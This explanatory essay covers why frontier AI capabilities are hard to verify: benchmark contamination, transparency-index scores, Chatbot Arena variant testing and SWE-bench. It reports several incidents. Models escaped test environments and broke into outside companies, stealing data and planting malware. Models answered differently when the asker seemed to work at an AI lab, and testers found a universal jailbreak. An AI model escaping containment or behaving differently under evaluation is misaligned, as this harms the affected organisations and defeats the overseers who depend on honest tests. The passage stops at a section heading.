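# Why it is hard to establish what frontier AI can do, where it is heading and who has it

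## What it takes to check a claim about frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached so far. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Governments base rules on what these models can do and investors use it to value companies, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models.

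In an August 2026 editorial for the journal *Science*, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz argued that outsiders are least able to check findings where they matter most. Holz is a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. He wrote after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' computer systems. He credited the companies for reporting this, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered the incidents, reproduced them or verified the accounts.

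Holz slightly overstates the case about discovery. The security team at Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's models broke into, noticed suspicious activity itself, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, an opinion piece supporting a US bill on independent verification. Still, a victim cannot tell from an intrusion in a server log which model caused it, what instructions the model had or how its developer had configured the test. Anthropic's case fits Holz's description better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody had detected either at the time.

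### Three questions

Most claims about frontier AI answer one of these:

1. What can the leading systems do?
2. How fast do they improve?
3. Which developers hold which capabilities?

A capability is what a system can do when it has suitable tools, instructions and computing budget, whether or not anyone has tested it. Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may still succeed with better tools or more time, so a measured capability is usually a lower bound. Developers freely use the phrase "state of the art", which means the best result achieved on a stated task under stated conditions. The phrase means very little if they leave out the task and conditions.

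Measuring how fast AI systems improve requires at least two comparable results. If the test, the tools or the scoring changed between them, the difference combines progress with the effect of the change in method.

It is even harder to establish who has which capabilities, because developers do not release everything they build. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, write that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones the public can use. A ranking of released models therefore partly reflects what each developer has chosen to release. Even deciding which models count as frontier models can require measurement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes them as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public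 safety, and a regulator who adopts that wording cannot tell which models a rule covers until someone has measured them.

Ground truth would settle such questions. It is a reference record, established independently of whoever makes a claim, that others can use to check the claim. Weather forecasters get one every day. In AI, mathematics comes closest to providing one. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts the summer's hacking disclosures with new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which came with proofs that others could check. (Taylor set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company.) A valid proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how many attempts the system needed or how much help it had. A claim such as "this model can break into a corporate network" has no equivalent proof, so the only way to check it is more testing.

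### Five conditions

An outsider who wants to check an answer to any of the three questions needs five things:

1. Access to the system, in the version that the claim is about.
2. A valid test, one that measures what its makers claim it measures.
3. A stated and repeatable set-up, so that someone else can run the test the same way.
4. A checker without a stake in the result.
5. Published evidence, in enough detail for a reader to judge the conclusion.

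Checkers can have different levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internals, above all its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Outside-the-box access adds information about how the developer trained and tested the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Many checkers don't even get black-box access. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, was not open to the public, so researchers at Holz's institute and elsewhere who wanted to study its hacking abilities had to commission tests from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026).

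Government testers run into limits too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, within six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed. Access to documents alone may not help much either. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. According to Chiodo, auditors with a million documents get as little done as auditors with none, because they mainly need access to people.

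The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but benchmark scores can mislead. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions let models reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates scores. Contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data, also inflates them. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data had inadvertently included several standard benchmarks. Benchmarks can also miss problems that matter in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

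Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, see these as symptoms of one process, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. Once people know how they will be assessed, they work to improve the measure, and it stops tracking what it stood for. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour while the test lasted. They overstate the case when they write that AI models learn from an evaluation while it is still running. The model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary benchmark run, and the adaptation comes later, when a developer trains the next version with the benchmark in mind. The Volkswagen comparison has some experimental support. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the person asking. Krywko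 reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work at an AI lab.

A score also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits, and on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. More computing time per answer can raise results on mathematics and science questions without any change to the model. Results also depend on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of 2025 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take 25 minutes. A developer could accurately report either figure. Casper and colleagues insist that auditors state what access they had and which methods they used, because nobody can interpret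 an audit's results otherwise.

Freedman and Hadfield argue for disinterested checkers by pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly, and that public companies do not sign off their own accounts. Money is the obvious threat to a checker's independence, but not the only one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders review how a developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. A confirmatory assessment can catch an error, but the developer still chooses the questions. Social ties can also weaken independence. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was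 "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

If a benchmark's makers publish its questions, they can end up in training data and spoil the test, but keeping them private means everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. No arrangement fully avoids both problems, so test makers have to choose which one to accept.

### Who supplies the evidence, and who pays

Developers supply the most information about frontier AI. They pay for their own tests, have full access to their models, and publish selected results in system cards, reports released with a new model that describe its tests and safeguards. Researchers now score developers on how much they disclose, and a few laws, such as California's SB 53, require developers to share some information about risks.

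Benchmark makers are mostly university groups, nonprofits and companies, funded by grants, donations or their own budgets. They can test any model that is for sale. For an unreleased model, they depend on its developer, who either gives them access or reports a score they cannot check.

Trackers collect results from many tests and make them comparable. The best known is Epoch AI, an independent research organisation. The field relies on it heavily, and Bengio and colleagues use its data for their charts of benchmark scores, training compute and training costs. Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, run their own tests, sometimes before a model's release if the developer permits it. Philanthropy has funded much of this outside work. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (2025) calls that funding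 unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, but the institutes depend largely on the developers for access. Companies let them test models before release, but Transformer complained in April 2026 that a company had no obligation to listen to what the institutes found.

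### Reasons to overstate and reasons to withhold

Developers gain from appearing to be ahead, because it attracts investors, customers and scarce researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it announced that its research team had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release. This may well be true, but the claim also appeals to investors, and no outsider could observe the training run. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, accepted the claim and observed that policy on automated AI research rests mostly on faith in the laboratories.

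Developers have about as strong an incentive to disclose little and understate what their models can do. Describing a new method helps rivals, and reporting a dangerous capability invites regulators. Such a report may also trigger a developer's own commitments. Several companies have published safety frameworks with "if-then" commitments, which require costly safeguards or even a halt to development if a model crosses a set capability threshold. These commitments give a company a reason to measure its models' capabilities as low. The record so far gives some reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

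A single statement is often both a boast and an admission, so one can't simply discount boasts and believe admissions. When Anthropic warned that Mythos could find and exploit security holes on its own, it drew attention to a hazard and also told potential customers that it had built something very powerful. Because it is often unclear which way a statement is biased, the five conditions matter more than guesses about motive.

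Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, the clearest being the need to protect model weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models of its time at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief could take the result by copying a file. The paper adds that stolen weights raise problems of misuse and national security. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property, competition and security as proper grounds for keeping training data private, though they note that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Tests for dangerous capabilities may involve parts of weapons development, which should not be put online. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports that regulators, copyright holders and people whose medical care or bail depends partly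 on a model demand transparency, while sceptics raise objections that include trade secrets, data privacy and public safety.

Outsiders may be able to check a claim even when the evidence for it stays secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep and secure access to non-public information, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), also calls for confidential ways to verify claims. Readers would then see a conclusion without the evidence behind it, so they would depend far more on the auditor's independence. Control over redactions also matters. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material from an evaluator's findings, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

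### The gaps that the International AI Safety Report describes

Bengio and colleagues had more help than almost anyone else who has surveyed the field. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among those who commented on drafts, and the writing team kept full discretion over the text. Bengio and colleagues still concluded that no single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities exists. Existing reviews, including their own, are snapshots. Researchers also have no accepted taxonomy of capabilities, so a policymaker who wants the whole picture has to assemble it from benchmarks that divide up the subject differently.

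Most developers do not track or disclose contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a score reflects memorization. Results also change with the choice of examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. Scientists usually check a result by replicating it. Outsiders can repeat a test on a finished model if the developer lets them, but almost none can afford to repeat the training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and if the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

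A review of what AI can do may be out of date within months. The review by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025. It listed solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. By August, Taylor was citing an OpenAI system's novel mathematical results. How much insight those results took is debatable, but a reader relying on the February list in August would not have known the question was open.

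## What developers disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave test results but withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety. AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* reported that many developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, had become increasingly secretive about training.

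That October, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model that companies can build many products on. The index scores companies on how much they disclose about their leading models. It records which developers publish the information an outsider would need to check a claim, but it doesn't involve testing the models.

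### How the scoring works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 are "upstream" indicators about the data, computing and other resources that go into a model. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 "downstream" indicators concern how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, set out what earns each point. Three of the indicators bear directly on capability claims:

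- **Train-test overlap.** The developer must measure and disclose how far its training data overlaps with the data it uses to test capabilities. This is the contamination problem, and none of the 13 companies earned the point.
- **External reproducibility of capabilities evaluation.** The developer must publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests. Only IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did so.
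- **Capabilities taxonomy.** The developer must list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training that tunes a model for particular tasks. Seven companies earned this point.

The criteria were looser before 2025. A company could earn a point for describing several capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". According to the copy of the criteria in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, it could earn another for any meaningful breakdown of the data by copyright status, even one that fell short of legal standards.

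The researchers have also changed how they gather information. In 2023 they searched public documents on ten companies, which scored 37 points on average. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 agreed. The average rose to 58, largely because companies disclosed new information in their reports, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the indicators and approached 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on eight. The 2023 edition relied on human searches alone, so it may well have missed some disclosures.

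Two researchers score every answer independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Each company then sees its provisional score and can correct it or disclose more. This stage raised the 2025 scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A score therefore partly measures how much work a company puts into the process, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

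### The 2025 results

The average fell from 58 to just under 41, which the paper's abstract rounds down to 40. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

| Company and model scored in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | 56 | 72 | Company |
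| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 67–75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI (o3) | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek (R1) | not scored | 32 | Index team |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | not scored | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral (Medium 3) | 55 | 18 | Index team |
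| Midjourney (V7) | not scored | 14 | Index team |
| xAI (Grok 3) | not scored | 14 | Index team |

The figure for AI21 Labs is a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports only that the company's score fell by less than ten points.

Companies disclose least about how they build their models. On average they earned 9 of the 34 upstream points, against 14 of 30 for the model and 18 of 36 downstream. They scored lowest on the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the points, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. They earned 26% on computing. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training runs used. Companies disclosed nearly as little about what happens after release, earning 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for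 impact.

IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose what their models cost to build. IBM reported $10 million for one Granite model and Writer reported $7–8 million for its model, a small fraction of the cost of a leading model. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that used the most, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Outsiders therefore depend on estimates for frontier models.

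Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored far higher on average than the rest. The four in this group (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. Companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This is plausible, but Amazon scored only 39, close to Google and OpenAI. Amazon is also the only one of the four in the Frontier Model Forum, so competition at the frontier may matter more than the type of customer, though four companies are too few to settle the question.

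Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. The five developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, outscored the others on average. Most of that lead came from IBM and AI21 Labs, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba finished in the bottom half.

### How much of the fall is real

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in which companies were scored. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 were not scored in 2025, and four others were added. The new companies averaged 21.5 points, while the five that left had averaged about 63, an estimate made by subtracting the other nine companies' scores from the 2024 total. Among the eight companies with exact scores in both years, the average fell by just under 6 points, from 52.9 to 47.1. Including AI21 Labs, the ninth company scored in both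 years, barely changes this.

The smaller figure is too reassuring about frontier AI because it includes large gains by IBM and Writer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, fell from an average of 49.6 to 38.4. They are the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index scored in both years.

The new indicators account for some of those 11 points, but the published averages don't show how many. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues report no separate average for those nine. Stricter criteria presumably lowered scores, but some changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can earn credit by explaining that a supplier holds the information they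 lack.

Individual answers give better evidence, and they show that some companies did disclose less, whatever the scoring rules. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), but gave no figure in 2025. Meta described prohibited behaviours for Llama 2 in a technical report, but published no such report for Llama 4.

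Other losses are harder to interpret. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the researchers scored it on an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024, while the index team had to compile the 2025 one. In 2025, reports written by the team averaged 25 points and those written by companies averaged 54, probably because companies can reveal things that no search would find and because secretive companies are less likely to take part. On six indicators that any outsider could check from public material, companies that wrote their own reports still did better, with 4.6 points against 3.5.

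Meta lost the hardware point in 2025 because it left out how many chips it had used, though its disclosure was arguably more informative than the year before. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and in 2025 it disclosed 7.38 million hours of use on H100 chips. Chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute, since a chip count is of little use without knowing how long the chips ran.

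Disclosure by the leading developers declined between 2024 and 2025, but the drop among companies scored in both years was much smaller than the 17-point figure suggests. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early October 2026. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to improve in later editions, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

### From the GPT-4 report to system cards

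By 2025, developers commonly withheld much of what OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 earned no points for disclosures about computing or the properties of their training data. OpenAI also earned none for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The researchers counted anything the companies had made public, so the models' system cards cannot have contained the missing information.

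OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about risks than their overall scores suggest. They were among only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Both published evidence on how well their safeguards worked and, unlike Google and Meta, named outside organisations that had evaluated risks.

They disclose much less about capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each earned one of the four capability points, for publishing results at all. None of them published the code and prompts behind the results, so readers cannot repeat the tests. Nor did any of them disclose how much the tests overlapped with their training data or list the skills they had optimised for.

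Newer documents sometimes disclose less than older ones. The system card for GPT-4 described how OpenAI enforced its usage policies, with human reviewers, automated detection, warnings and bans, but the o3 card had far less on the subject. Developers may also publish documents late. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's team, Google took so long to publish its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

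Developers' reasons for withholding information have hardly changed since GPT-4. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google argued that its computing figures, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its approach. IBM and Writer publish such figures, but they have less to lose because their models are much cheaper to build. Still, some worries about security seem exaggerated. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to score the point for that indicator, and Wan and colleagues think this much disclosure does little or no harm to security.

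### What a point is worth

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards a point when a company's statement meets the criterion. The researchers do not audit the statement, so an undetected false answer would earn the same point as a true one.

EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, objected to the whole approach in a 2023 critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. It complained mainly that the index measured how well companies document a commercial product. GPT-4 had scored 48, including half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it built the model. Releasing the weights and the training data, which lets researchers check many claims, was worth only three points. EleutherAI also predicted that companies would hire staff to write documents for the checklist without changing what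 they do. The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z, an openly released model that they thought the index had marked unfairly, or belonged to institutions involved in it. This gave them an interest in the matter but does not weaken their point about GPT-4.

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index paper conceded that companies can game transparency. When EleutherAI raised objections to the index, it was told that releasing weights earned points on six indicators, but it found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index answers the objections more convincingly. It admits that some of the old indicators rewarded disclosures of no use to anyone, and it requires code and prompts before counting a test as reproducible. OpenAI scored zero for basic model information. EleutherAI had also complained that developers who rent computing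 may not know how much energy they used, and the index now gives credit to companies that say so and name the supplier.

IBM's result partly supports both sides. Almost all of its answers copied the format of the examples the researchers supplied, much as EleutherAI predicted. But IBM also did more than paperwork. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to give outside parties such as auditors access to it. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which its researchers disclose and say did not affect the scores. Readers can check this to some extent, because the team publishes the companies' reports and explains its scoring decisions.

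A company's total score is of little use for comparing what models can do. Only four of the 100 points concern capabilities, and a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for disclosing train-test overlap, which none did. IBM scored more than twice as high as Anthropic or OpenAI because it disclosed more, which is not evidence that its Granite model is more capable than theirs.

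## Two public scoreboards: Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench

People who want to compare models' abilities mostly look at public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of anyone who visits its website. SWE-bench counts how many real programming problems a model can solve. Outsiders can inspect a good deal of both, so scores on them should be among the easiest claims about AI to check. Researchers checked them in 2025 and 2026 and found serious faults in both.

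### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project. Its 2024 paper, *Chatbot Arena*, lists Hugging Face and the investment firm a16z among the sponsors, and Google among the companies that gave partial support. The operator has since used the names LMArena and Arena.

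Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives every AI model a positive number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the votes between them. If a third model, C, has a strength of 0.5, A should beat C 86% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. As *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) explains, a logistic regression on the votes finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. The Arena converts these strengths into ratings on the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points only 53%.

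*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an investigation led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, sets out conditions these ratings must meet to be reliable. A model's published rating has to come from an unbiased sample of its results. The mix of questions has to stay roughly constant; otherwise, a model that the operator has retired keeps a rating earned on questions people no longer ask. All the models also have to be linked through common opponents.

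Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced "style control" in August 2024, which adds an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and lists to the regression (LMSYS, 2024). This roughly separates the effect of an answer's content from that of its presentation.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, and the Arena ranked a version of it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction noting that Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

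LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the questions and answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth under style control. LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd.

LMArena said on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

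The 32nd place makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which uses an index combining many benchmarks, ranks the model 15th of the 101 tracked at its release. The two lists cover different models, so their ranks aren't directly comparable, but neither puts the released Maverick near second.

### What Singh and colleagues found

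Singh and colleagues assembled records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers. To learn about models under test whose names the Arena hid, they also collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and repeatedly asked these models which company had made them. They admit that this method will have misattributed some models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 model variants that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Providers did not have to publish the results of private tests, so they could try many variants and publish only the best result.

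The Arena also gives providers data about what its users ask. The paper estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some of this disparity arose because some models appeared in more battles than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, whereas no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day.

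To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, the model's win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its score slipped from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data made the model better at the kind of question Arena users ask and at little else. Arena questions also recur, with 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 coming up again word for word in January.

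LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper reports open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which got 8.9%. Together the two groups got 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. They still disagree about whether it is fair for two companies to receive a slightly larger share than 124 open models combined.

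LMArena's objection about ArenaHard is stronger. An OpenAI model, not human voters, judged those answers, so the headline gain of 112% (from 23.5% to 49.9%) is not a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection by noting that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. That supports using ArenaHard as a proxy for models in general, but much less so for a model trained specifically on Arena questions.

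The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was a secret privilege. LMArena pointed to a policy it had published in March 2024 and wrote that any provider could test as many variants as the system had capacity for. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. However, LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still described the private testing as "undisclosed".

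Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere has models on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues disclose that they began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena depends on its reputation, and since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to the laboratories it ranks (LMArena, 2025).

### What 27 tries are worth

It is unclear how much a company could gain by testing 27 variants and publishing the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and the result depends almost entirely on that spread.

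Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Chatbot Arena without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way. That margin is about twice the standard deviation, so the noise in each score has a standard deviation of roughly 11 points.

Now suppose a company submits 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1200. Their measured scores scatter around 1200 because of noise alone. For 27 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so

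expected best score ≈ 1200 + 2.0 × 11 = 1222

The company gains about 22 points without improving anything. LMArena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. If that gain comes only from noise, the standard deviation is about 5 points, and testing 27 variants would gain the company about 10 points.

A gain of 10 to 22 points can decide which model comes first, but it is too small to explain Maverick's drop of thirty places. The two identical copies were 17 points apart with four other models between them, so 22 points might be worth about five places.

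The noise also goes away if voters keep rating the chosen variant after its release, because the new votes will average 1200 and the lucky start will count for less and less. LMArena made this argument in its reply, and it is right about the noise.

Real variants aren't equally good, though. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which they considered about equally strong on internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap is probably noise, but a company that tests many versions will tend to find the one that suits Arena voters best, and new votes won't erase this advantage. LMArena sees no harm in this and, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, called optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is reasonable if one reads the Arena as a popularity contest, but it is a problem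 for anyone who reads it as a ranking of capability, because voters may prefer an answer for its tone.

### The Arena's rules since 2025

Arena has fixed the specific problem that Maverick exposed. Its policy in force in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants an early leaderboard score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

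Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes to the statistics. In July 2025 the operator began giving less weight to battles between models that meet often, which widened the margins of error. Since September 2025 it has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In its reply, LMArena had promised to do this only when more than ten models were tested in parallel. In May 2026 the operator corrected for two biases in votes from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

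Arena also publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions the model could hold given every model's margin of error. This is an improvement because readers can now see that a model in third place may be tied with the one in eighth.

The operator has changed little about private testing. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets providers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. A reader who sees a new model at the top of the table therefore doesn't know how many other variants its provider tested.

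### How a GitHub issue becomes a test

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, is scored automatically rather than by voters. Programmers who maintain open-source software on the website GitHub keep a public list of reported problems, called issues. When someone fixes an issue, they submit a code change, called a pull request, usually with tests that show it works. SWE-bench turns these records into an exam for AI models.

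Each SWE-bench problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark software then runs hidden tests, including some that failed on the old code and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass if the model hasn't broken anything else. A model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every test.

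Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so another correct fix may fail them. OpenAI recognised this early and paid software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. They kept 500, which OpenAI published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major release.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

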